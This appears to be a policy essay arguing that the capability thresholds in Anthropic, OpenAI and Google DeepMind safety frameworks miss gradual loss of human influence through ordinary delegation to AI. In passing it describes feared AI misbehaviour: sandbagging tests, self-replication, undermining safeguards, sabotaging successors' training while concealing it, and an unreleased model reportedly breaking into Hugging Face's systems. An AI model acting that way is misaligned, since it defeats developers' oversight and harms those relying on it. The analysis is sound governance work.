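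Tests also measure ability, while the loss depends on adoption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence that the two can change separately. It examined how long Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of these stretches nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The researchers would have expected a jump with each new model if greater ability alone had caused this, but the rise was smooth. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it 750 times.

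The study suggests that people can delegate more to a model without the model changing, and Anthropic concluded that existing models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them. It does not show that those users were losing control. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new ones, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests they had stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble. The longest stretches also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and the typical one lasted only about 45 seconds.

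Anthropic itself is a more striking example. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The two Anthropic authors who gave that figure said that AI could not yet design and train its own successors without people driving each step. In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model was still "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". Anthropic had therefore handed over most of a central task while its models remained, in its own judgement, well short of replacing the people who had done it. Those people still decide what to build, so Claude's share of the code doesn't measure its share of the decisions. Still, this is a large change in who does the work, and the threshold wasn't designed to detect it.

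Developers generally look for a malicious user or a misbehaving model, but in the earlier insurance example everyone uses the product as its maker intended. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual meaning of "loss of control", that people can no longer restrain an AI system, is too narrow for such cases. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues think this can happen with systems far below superintelligence, and has been possible for a long time.

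The problem would also be hard to spot in individual conversations. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes deferring to an AI assistant from being disempowered by it, because whether deference does harm depends on its effects, such as a distorted view of reality or value judgements that are not really the person's own. A claims manager who thinks about good advice before accepting it might type exactly the same words as one who has stopped thinking.

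Finally, a company may compare each release with what is already available, while the harm accumulates. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives an account of accumulative risk that challenges the conventional view, defended by the philosopher Toby Ord, that an existential catastrophe is a single decisive event. In a post about structural risk on the Effective Altruism Forum, Justin gives crude oil as an example of harm that builds up this way. Oil has contributed to rising seas, dirty air and aggressive petrostates, but it would be difficult to blame any particular seller or buyer.

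The problem gets worse when a developer considers only marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what other models already offer, because the baseline rises with each new model. Many small increases can then pass one after another, even if nobody would have accepted the total at the start. SaferAI found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors and warned that this could weaken their collective standards over time.

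A fixed baseline would avoid that problem. In its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. That works because testers can ask the same question about each new model. To use one for delegation, someone would have to keep measuring what people and institutions do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly warns that human control in armed forces could decrease so subtly that nobody would notice until people had already given up authority. It suggests adapting methods that track the same quantity over many years, but says researchers must first define clearly what they are measuring.

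### What the safeguards can do

Even if a model crossed a threshold, the remedies would have little effect on ordinary lawful use. For example, Anthropic's response to its broadest threshold, which covers models that could automate research, includes ambitious security projects, central logs of important AI development work, regular checks on whether Claude has acquired bad tendencies, and attempts by Anthropic's own staff to break the company's safeguards. All of these could be worth doing, but an insurer that wanted to replace its claims department could still buy the same service the next day.

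The more common safeguards have the same limitation. A filter has nothing to block when a customer asks whether a policy covers a burst pipe. Protecting a model's weights prevents theft, but the insurer pays to use the model. Monitoring would show the company's staff that the product was working well.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out what developers should do as capability rises but include little about who may obtain that capability. It proposes tiered access, which might keep a dangerous model away from careless or malicious users. But a respectable insurer would presumably qualify for whatever access it needed, and the harm comes from serving many such customers well.

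Withholding a model altogether would deprive all lawful users of its benefits, including hospitals and small firms. It would also do little to slow delegation if customers could buy from someone else.

Better tests would solve only part of the problem. Chin and colleagues divide a control loop into sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening, and the loop fails if any step fails. A company that measured delegation perfectly would still need a way to change it.

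### Which of these problems could a company fix?

A capability threshold cannot register how widely people adopt a model, because it depends only on facts about the model itself. It must give the same result in two worlds with the same models, however differently people use them. Moving the threshold or choosing another property of the model does not change this. For example, regulators have sometimes used training computation as a stand-in for danger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the amount of computation used in training is the same however many people use the model.

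A company could set thresholds for other abilities, such as running a claims department without staff, and test for them just as it tests whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. But a threshold low enough to cover useful office software would cover nearly every commercial model. Crossing it would show that displacement was possible, which most people already suspect, but not whether it was happening.

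The other problems come largely from companies' choices. Thresholds don't require a company to consider only malice and malfunction, assess its models separately, or compare each one with its competitors' latest products. A company could also choose remedies that affect how customers use its models, such as contract conditions. A framework can include usage thresholds, based on how widely people use a model or what they use it for. Anthropic's policy already has a trigger that depends partly on how heavily people rely on an AI system. The argument counts against relying on capability thresholds alone, but it doesn't prove that a safety framework could never register a loss of human influence.

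### Could a threshold for automated research give early warning?

A defender of the frameworks might reply that a broad capability threshold is still a good enough proxy. AI that could do the work of a leading company's researchers could presumably also process claims, draft contracts and answer customers' calls. If so, a threshold for automated research would provide warning of mass displacement before most of it happened, even though nobody designed it for that purpose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar category, AI self-improvement.

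I think this is the best of the replies, because the two-worlds example doesn't answer it. That example holds capability fixed, but in reality firms can't replace workers with AI that can't do the work, so a measure of capability must contain some information about how far displacement could go. Justin's post similarly proposes tracking a few transformative capabilities, much as climate scientists project the causes of warming before studying its effects. But he would track how those capabilities spread as well as how they develop, and a release test covers only their development.

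How much warning a research threshold would give depends on which jobs AI learns to do first. Anthropic will consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Some evidence suggests that AI will reach this threshold early. Anthropic focuses on AI research partly because it probably suits AI's current strengths, and in the company's study of agents, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions they took through its developer interface.

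Replacing every researcher at a leading AI company requires far more capability than an insurer needs. The insurer's system only has to handle claims well and cheaply enough to beat the alternative. Much routine office work could disappear while AI researchers still had jobs, in which case the threshold's warning would come late.

METR found a similar weakness in Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk from automated research. Anthropic had treated AI research as an "early proxy" for the automation of research in other fields. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says this is probably right but asks for an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing early signs of automation across fields. The assumption needs more support if it is extended to claims handling, teaching and public administration, which are less like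 AI research than other research fields are.

The reviewers also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research before it fully replaced researchers. It might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the overall direction. Similarly, an insurance company's directors might still set its strategy while its staff no longer decided any claims. Neither change would trigger a threshold that required full replacement. The part of Anthropic's definition about the pace of progress is meant to catch the acceleration of research, but it wouldn't catch the change at the insurance company.

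The measurement is also less precise than the word "threshold" suggests. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could, with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%". Five initially gave a different answer, and Anthropic then contacted them to clarify what they had meant. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied substantially on outside evidence. Anthropic had said in February that this capability was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

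By August, Anthropic was reporting signs that its models were getting faster at automating research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its Fable 5.1 system card described the model's contribution to the pace of the company's research as in line with current trends. Both statements may be true, but they are little help in deciding when to prepare for mass unemployment.

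Crossing the threshold would still be useful news. Anthropic says it would publish its findings and have at least one independent expert review them, and governments or unions could act on the result even if the company's own remedies did nothing for workers. But a model crosses a threshold only once. After that, the threshold provides no information about how quickly firms are delegating, and in the ten-year example the entire loss could happen after the warning. It would also be a very poor guide to whether people were losing influence over culture or the state. A research threshold seems a reasonable proxy for the technical possibility of mass displacement, but it is a weak one for lost influence.

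### What if no single release makes a difference?

One could also accept that the harm is real but deny that any release rule could prevent it. Suppose every developer in the example skipped one quarter's release, and firms delegated nothing new in that quarter. After ten years, people would make 30.5 of the original 100 decisions instead of 29.6. If only one developer skipped a release, the difference would be even smaller. A reviewer could not honestly call that one release unacceptable because of its effect on human influence.

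This is correct if the reviewer has to ask whether one release, taken alone, does serious harm. But societies often regulate contributions that are individually too small to matter. No single car measurably changes a city's air, but exhaust limits work because they apply to every car. In the example, cutting the rate of delegation from 3% to 1.5% would leave people with about 55 decisions after ten years instead of 30. If only one of the five developers withdrew and its customers did not go elsewhere, people would keep about 38. If those customers switched to the other four developers, people would still keep only about 30.

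Exhaust limits are also set in grams of pollution, which add up across cars, so a regulator can work backwards from the air quality it wants to the amount each car may emit. Capability thresholds rely on measures such as scores on biology questions, which do not add up across models. A release rule could therefore affect a cumulative harm, but only if it applied to nearly everyone and measured something that accumulates, and the present thresholds do neither.

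### Does a safety framework have to cover everything?

Capability thresholds are meant to detect particular risks, and it would be unreasonable to fault them for missing others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes safety frameworks as useful under specific conditions and for certain risks that have a credible pathway to harm. It notes that they also give less attention to unlawful surveillance and to sexual images made without consent, so structural risks are not the only omission. Anthropic says its policy is not meant to be comprehensive and that it addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

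This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the omission makes the frameworks worthless. A test that helps prevent an epidemic is worth having even if it doesn't measure effects on employment. But it doesn't change the argument's conclusion, which is only that people could lose most of their influence while every model passed. It would be a mistake to treat a series of passed tests as evidence that AI is safe for society in general.

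Companies sometimes encourage that broader reading. Anthropic also describes its policy as part of how it tries to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs for the world at large. A policy with that aim can't leave out a potentially large cost just because its tests were designed for something else. A narrow tool also needs to be paired with some way of noticing dangers it wasn't designed for, but most of the companies SaferAI reviewed scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified.

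## What do the companies' frameworks say about these risks?

The frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all contain wording that could cover, or comes close to covering, a gradual loss of human influence, but none sets a threshold that such a loss would trigger. The wording still matters because companies revise their frameworks often and could more easily add a harm that already fits their definitions than one their rules exclude.

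| Framework | Harms in scope | What the thresholds cover | Wording closest to structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical threats; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The most severe potential harms, such as existential threats | Two levels of chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | "Fundamental destabilization of global systems" |
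| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | "Severe" risks, with no figure attached | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Names "structural risks" |

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two groups. It measures those in its "Tracked Categories" before each release that the framework covers, and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. Its "Research Categories" are for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but are not ready for that treatment. To be tracked, a capability has to create a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

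- **Plausible:** it is possible to identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the scale in the table.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those resources using the tools of about 2021.
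- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because there is no feasible way to remedy it.

On a fair reading, gradual disempowerment meets OpenAI's first criterion, which requires only that someone can identify a path to severe harm. Kulveit and colleagues describe one, although critics dispute how likely several of its steps are. OpenAI also applied this criterion fairly leniently to AI self-improvement, which it tracks partly because a rapid acceleration in capabilities "could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences".

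The outcome is also new, at least at full scale, because no government in 2021 could have run a country with hardly any human workers, however much it spent. Milder versions, such as monopolies and oil-funded states, existed long before frontier AI, so a modest shift of power towards the owners of capital might not count as new.

The word "or" in the fifth criterion allows it to cover a gradual harm that nobody can reverse. A permanent loss of influence would qualify, but a wave of unemployment that a government could relieve with benefits and retraining would not. Even if the loss were reversible for most of its course, OpenAI would not have to wait until it was too late to act, because the criterion concerns what the outcome would be like "once realized". OpenAI can judge that in advance, just as it judges an epidemic that has not started. Whether the loss would be permanent is still in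 dispute.

The severity criterion is harder to apply. If AI took the jobs of ten million people who each earned $50,000 a year, and they found no other work, they would lose $500 billion in the first year, which seems to meet OpenAI's threshold. But their employers would save the same wages, minus the cost of the AI, and if the firms produced as much as before, an economist might call most of the loss a transfer rather than damage. Lost influence is even harder to value in dollars. In the earlier budget example, the government could end up richer while depending less on its workers. Mass destitution or extinction would count as severe harm, but the definition might never cover a country whose citizens live comfortably and have no power.

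The measurability criterion is the main obstacle to adding the risk. OpenAI could test whether a model can process insurance claims or draft legislation. Supporters could argue that such tests are enough, because the criterion mentions only the *potential* for harm, and AI that can't do a job has no potential to displace the people who do it. They could also point out that tests for biological threats don't measure how many people want to start an epidemic.

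The number of people who want to start an epidemic probably changes slowly, so much of the change in that risk comes from jumps in what models can do. But firms and ministries can become far more willing to delegate to AI within a few years, even if the models stay the same. The effect on people's influence then depends on who owns the AI and what the law requires. Capability tests would therefore track the potential for displacement loosely, and the potential for lost influence even more loosely. On a strict reading, gradual disempowerment fails one criterion, which is enough to keep it off the list.

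Gradual disempowerment would also be hard to nominate, because OpenAI's criteria apply to capabilities and a loss of influence is a condition of society. Someone would have to propose a capability that stands in for it, such as running an organisation without staff.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to this whole approach because it covers only specific, named and measurable risks. OpenAI can reasonably reply that if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company can always deny that it has. Outside reviewers already complain that many commitments are too vague to check. But this defence only concerns where to set thresholds, and a company can study a danger before it knows how to measure it.

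OpenAI's Research Categories exist partly for that purpose. They include areas that need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, and OpenAI promises to develop its account of each threat, improve the measurements and publish summaries where feasible. Gradual disempowerment would seem to need exactly this kind of work. The five current categories are:

- acting over long periods without human direction
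- deliberately underperforming in tests, known as sandbagging
- surviving and replicating without human help
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological threats

The first four concern what a model might do by itself or against its developer, and the last is a weapons risk. None of them covers what happens when customers rely on a model that works properly.

Growing reliance on an existing model would not normally prompt a new assessment either. OpenAI reassesses a model after a significant change in how it is deployed, but its examples are changes that OpenAI makes itself, such as releasing the weights, letting users train the model further or adding major features. An insurer moving its whole claims department onto last year's model would not be a change of this kind.

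### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI used to track persuasion, the capability on its list most clearly connected to human influence over culture and politics, but it removed the category in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

OpenAI said it removed persuasion because the risks did not fit its criteria, including its definition of severe harm, and because many of the challenges required solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways. Its rules for model behaviour prohibit using its products to manipulate political views, and its usage policies ban political campaigning and lobbying. It also investigates influence operations and has supported bills in Florida and California on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

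The second reason, that society has to solve the problem, would apply equally well to labour displacement and most other structural risks. If that were enough to exclude a harm, the framework would leave out structural risks by design. But the need for a societal solution is not one of the five criteria, and OpenAI doesn't treat it as disqualifying elsewhere. It tracks biological and cyber capabilities while also expecting other institutions to help. Its planned responses to the most dangerous biological capabilities include contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness, and its planned responses to cyberattacks include work on policies and tools for cyberdefence.

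The first reason is stronger. An epidemic has a death toll, but it is hard to say how many deaths or dollars of damage result from a change in what people believe. Adding lost influence to the framework would present the same difficulty.

OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 mainly to meet legal requirements. This framework covers "harmful manipulation" alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. At the time, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

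OpenAI has defined capability tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where it describes its approach as exploratory. It thinks monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing a model beforehand, which is close to the critics' argument about structural risk. But OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, in which somebody is trying to manipulate the public. Monitoring for such campaigns might miss a drift in people's tastes and beliefs caused by years of talking to popular assistants, because nobody may have intended it.

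OpenAI also uses "loss of control" narrowly in this document, to mean that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A ministry might be able to switch off its AI system at any time but have no staff left who could do the work without it. It would have lost a good deal of control over its own affairs, but probably not control of the model in OpenAI's sense.

The document also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in property damage or losses, when these result from "a single incident". A harm that builds up over many small decisions would fit that part of the definition badly, however large the total.

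### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting its main framework. The immediate reasons were that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that early evidence suggested Astra might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks.

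OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains why the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. OpenAI wanted "a broader approach" than the existing framework, with safeguards that would apply throughout training as well as at release. These were monitoring models for worrying behaviour, making them less likely to misbehave, and limiting what they could access. Its reasons did not include employment, delegation by customers or other effects on society.

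OpenAI kept using the 2025 framework while it worked on the new one, and assessed Astra against it in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. Later that month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the evidence a developer should assemble before continuing a major training run, and OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify them. In November it published an overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which mainly covered how to contain models during research, test and monitor them inside the company, and prevent misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI had not published a rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December.

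These changes would make the framework apply earlier in a model's life but would do little to widen the range of harms it covers. OpenAI could still add harms before it publishes the new version. For now, it addresses jobs outside the framework, listing workforce and economic transition among its public policy priorities (OpenAI, 2026).

### Anthropic's broad definition and four thresholds

Anthropic's 2023 policy left "broader societal processes" out of scope. The current version defines "catastrophic risk" more broadly, as the worst harm that advanced AI might do, and gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Anthropic says it intends the plain meaning of the term, so it sets no minimum number of deaths or minimum cost.

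Gradual disempowerment fits this definition well if it would be an existential catastrophe, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. It is less clear whether "destabilization" applies, because an economy that AI runs smoothly for a few owners could be very stable, and that stability would be part of the problem for everyone else.

Anthropic's safeguards depend on four thresholds, none of which concerns people being displaced or losing influence. Two cover chemical and biological weapons. The other two, which cover misaligned AI and automated research, are more closely related to these risks.

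Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the AI could commit sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this risk to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety, and says it might later matter in governments.

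Suppose a government lets a capable model decide all its benefit claims, manage its payments and advise ministers on the budget. If the model had enough access to commit serious sabotage, Anthropic would recommend that the developer make a strong argument that no such sabotage will happen. The developer might restrict the model's access, monitor its actions, and present evidence that it has no tendency to deceive people. A convincing argument would meet Anthropic's recommendation, but the government would still depend on the model as much as before. It might even delegate more, since it would have good evidence that the model is honest.

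Under this threshold, therefore, reliance matters because a disloyal system could exploit it, whereas Kulveit and colleagues also worry about reliance on loyal systems. Still, Anthropic has accepted that the same model can be more dangerous when people depend on it more, which is why its table refers to a "capability or usage threshold". Anthropic does not specify how much reliance would meet the threshold.

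The threshold for automated research sounds more structural. It covers AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Anthropic's examples of such fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. "Global balance of power" most naturally refers to power between countries, which might hardly change if citizens in every country lost influence at a similar rate. Advances in robotics could displace a great many manual workers, but for now Anthropic's evaluations for this threshold cover only AI research.

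A July 2026 revision shows how gradual change can fall short of even this threshold. Anthropic considered a case in which AI research continues at its usual pace but would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It concluded that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend would probably continue rather than speed up. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but it means AI could take over a growing share of the research without meeting the part of the threshold about pace, as long as the overall pace stayed the same. The other part would be met only once AI could replace the researchers entirely.

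Anthropic says this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", even though it concerns work that its own staff do. This difficulty gives some support to OpenAI's insistence on measurability. Measuring how much influence people have lost across a whole economy would surely be harder.

The same row of the table also touches on the concentration of power, which some critics of the disempowerment scenario consider the more likely danger. Anthropic recommends that developers show that even malicious insiders could not use the AI to significantly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require internal rules that nobody could get around, "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic makes this recommendation for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone. The safeguard is also aimed at people with bad intentions,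 whereas in the critics' scenario a few owners and officials might become enormously powerful simply because the market and the law allow it.

### What Anthropic's Risk Reports have to explain

The four thresholds set a minimum for the Risk Reports that Anthropic has committed to publishing every three to six months. Each report must cover the threats in the table and give the company's criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess. Anthropic could therefore assess gradual disempowerment in its next report without changing its policy. If it doesn't, its published criteria should allow outsiders to see why and dispute the reason, as OpenAI's five criteria do.

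Anthropic must also explain whether it believes "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits". This comparison could easily become lopsided, because a broad account of the benefits and a short list of risks would make almost any model look worthwhile. If an insurer uses Claude to settle claims faster and more cheaply, Anthropic could reasonably count that among the benefits. But the claims handlers' lost wages, and any loss of bargaining power that followed, would count against the model only if Anthropic had first identified displacement as a catastrophic risk.

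The officer in charge of Anthropic's policy also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. In principle, Anthropic could notice during this review that a customer plans to hand over a large public function to AI. But the officer checks contracts against the policy as it stands, and a contract to automate lawful office work would not obviously conflict with it.

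### Google DeepMind names structural risks

Google DeepMind sets its highest thresholds for automated AI research at the levels where "misalignment, misuse and structural risks" may become severe. It reasons that models with these abilities could reduce society's capacity to manage AI risks, which would make several other kinds of harm more likely.

Google DeepMind's framework treats structural risk only as something that automated AI research might make worse. The connection is sensible, because if AI research sped up greatly, legislators and courts would have less time to respond to each change, and companies might be under more pressure to delegate decisions before they understood the consequences. But the framework has no threshold for structural risks that arise from ordinary use, and its glossary does not define "structural risk".

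Google DeepMind names structural risks among its reasons for caution, but it borrows its safeguards from work on other problems. It defines its deployment safeguards as measures to counter "the misuse or misaligned expression of critical capabilities", which leaves out structural risks. Its suggestions include monitoring, auditing, training the model to behave as intended, and limiting what it can do. For more detail, it refers readers to a 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues, who deliberately set structural risks aside. Some of these safeguards might still help; for instance, strict security could prevent a theft that would set off a destabilising race.

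Google DeepMind also has a threshold for harmful manipulation, the kind of risk that OpenAI removed from its main framework. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings and severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls the threshold exploratory and places it under misuse. Like OpenAI's newer document, it is better suited to a person using a model to manipulate others than to a slow cultural change that nobody planned.

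Google DeepMind argues against very costly security for manipulative models at this threshold, partly because of the "lower velocity of harm scenarios". If someone stole such a model, the harm would spread more slowly than a cyberattack or an epidemic might, and society would have a chance to defend itself. It is reasonable to spend the most on dangers that leave no time to react, but slowness helps only if people notice the harm and can still act. In the disempowerment scenario, people may notice late, and they may have less power to respond each year.

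Google DeepMind treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model is below every threshold. This rule makes sense for epidemics, because a model that cannot help a novice with any stage of making a weapon probably won't contribute much to an epidemic. It doesn't work for displacement, because the insurer's claims system could be below every threshold and still contribute to displacement.

The judgement therefore covers only the dangers on the list. Google DeepMind says it continues to look for other areas where severe risks might arise and will update its approach. In April 2026 it added thresholds for harms that are significant but not severe, though only for weapons and misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had already noted the limited scope of such frameworks in general.

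### Thresholds that already depend on use

All three companies have nonetheless gone beyond testing what a model can do in one area, which is AI research.

OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement has two alternative triggers: a superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the second trigger a "lagging indicator", since it would appear only after AI had changed the pace of work. Google DeepMind sets one of its thresholds at the point where a model "has been used to accelerate AI development", with substantially faster progress as a result. Anthropic's threshold can also depend on the pace of progress it observes.

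A company could not apply these triggers with a laboratory test of the model alone. If two companies had the same model but only one let it do most of the research, that company might see progress accelerate and conclude that it had crossed the threshold, while the other saw no change. These triggers can therefore detect the effects of relying on a model, which the capability thresholds in the earlier two-worlds example could not.

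The companies can do this because they are measuring themselves. Google DeepMind explains that it may use information about its own progress because it does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. But in insurance or public administration, its customers know far more than it does about who makes the decisions. A developer might see that an insurer sends it a million claims a month but not know whether anyone reads the answers before the insurer acts on them.

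## How does competition between developers affect the frameworks?

Competition between AI developers is itself a structural risk, and it affects what they are willing to promise in their frameworks. A company that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers and researchers to a rival that doesn't, and its managers face that pressure whatever their own values. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic had already rewritten its policy in February because of this pressure.

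### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause whenever its models became too capable for its safety measures, citing a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

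The policy now separates what Anthropic expects to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry. The difference is clearest in security. Once a model can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers protect its weights to roughly Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND meant to stop thieves working for states. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects at that stage, but does not promise to reach the standard. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals against which it will grade itself.

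Williams and Freund assess the rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the AI governance research group GovAI. They point out that the old promise always had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy had a broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

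The rewrite therefore mainly changed the default plan for future safeguards, while Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. Anthropic used to plan for strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if its rivals were careless. It now plans for weaker ones, which it will strengthen if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when nobody outside a rival company knows how careful that company is, because Anthropic then follows its default, which is now the weaker safeguards.

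Williams and Freund report another reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any threshold with such consequences creates this incentive. A threshold for lost human influence would probably make the problem worse, because the evidence would be vaguer and easier to interpret in the company's favour.

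### When Anthropic would still delay a model

In an appendix, Anthropic explains how its rivals' behaviour would affect its own. Two of its commitments involve delay, and both apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it would delay development and release as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. This commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is instead strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic would match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay until it could.

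Anthropic also makes a milder commitment for ordinary improvements. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's commitments to delay don't cover the situation that prompted the rewrite, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The first commitment doesn't apply if a competitor is close behind, nor the second if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but outsiders would find that intention hard to check. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

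### Arguments from marginal risk

When AI risk is already high across the industry, a company can argue that its own model adds little. Anthropic allows itself this marginal risk argument on several conditions. It will acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. It must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how much the comparison affected its decision, and what benefits come from going ahead. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

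OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a similar clause. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with high or critical capabilities in some area without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area. It has to judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but how far it may lower its requirements still depends on the least careful developer's safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks.

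Google DeepMind says in its framework that some measures would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them.

This reasoning is strongest when a second dangerous model adds little risk. For example, a novice who can already get help with a pathogen from one unprotected model gains little from another. The reasoning would apply even more easily to displacement, since customers can lawfully buy the same service from another developer. Anthropic's rule on absolute risk would require the company to acknowledge the total risk only if it counted displacement as a catastrophic risk.

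### A game with two developers

A simple game shows why developers might race even if they would all prefer to slow down. Two developers, A and B, each choose to restrain themselves or race, without knowing the other's choice. The scores are invented and represent how good each outcome is for each developer, with A's score first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
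| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B restrains itself, developer A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining itself and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A by one point either way, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had restrained themselves.

Now suppose that an outside body, such as a government, takes 2 points from any developer that races. A developer that races alone gets 2 points instead of 4, and if both race, each gets 0. Restraint is then better whatever the rival does, because it gets a developer 3 points rather than 2 if the rival restrains itself, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both developers therefore restrain themselves, and neither loses any points.

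Any penalty above 1 would be enough if every developer that raced received it. But if the outside body caught only half of them, the average penalty from a fine of 2 would be only 1, and racing would be no worse than restraint.

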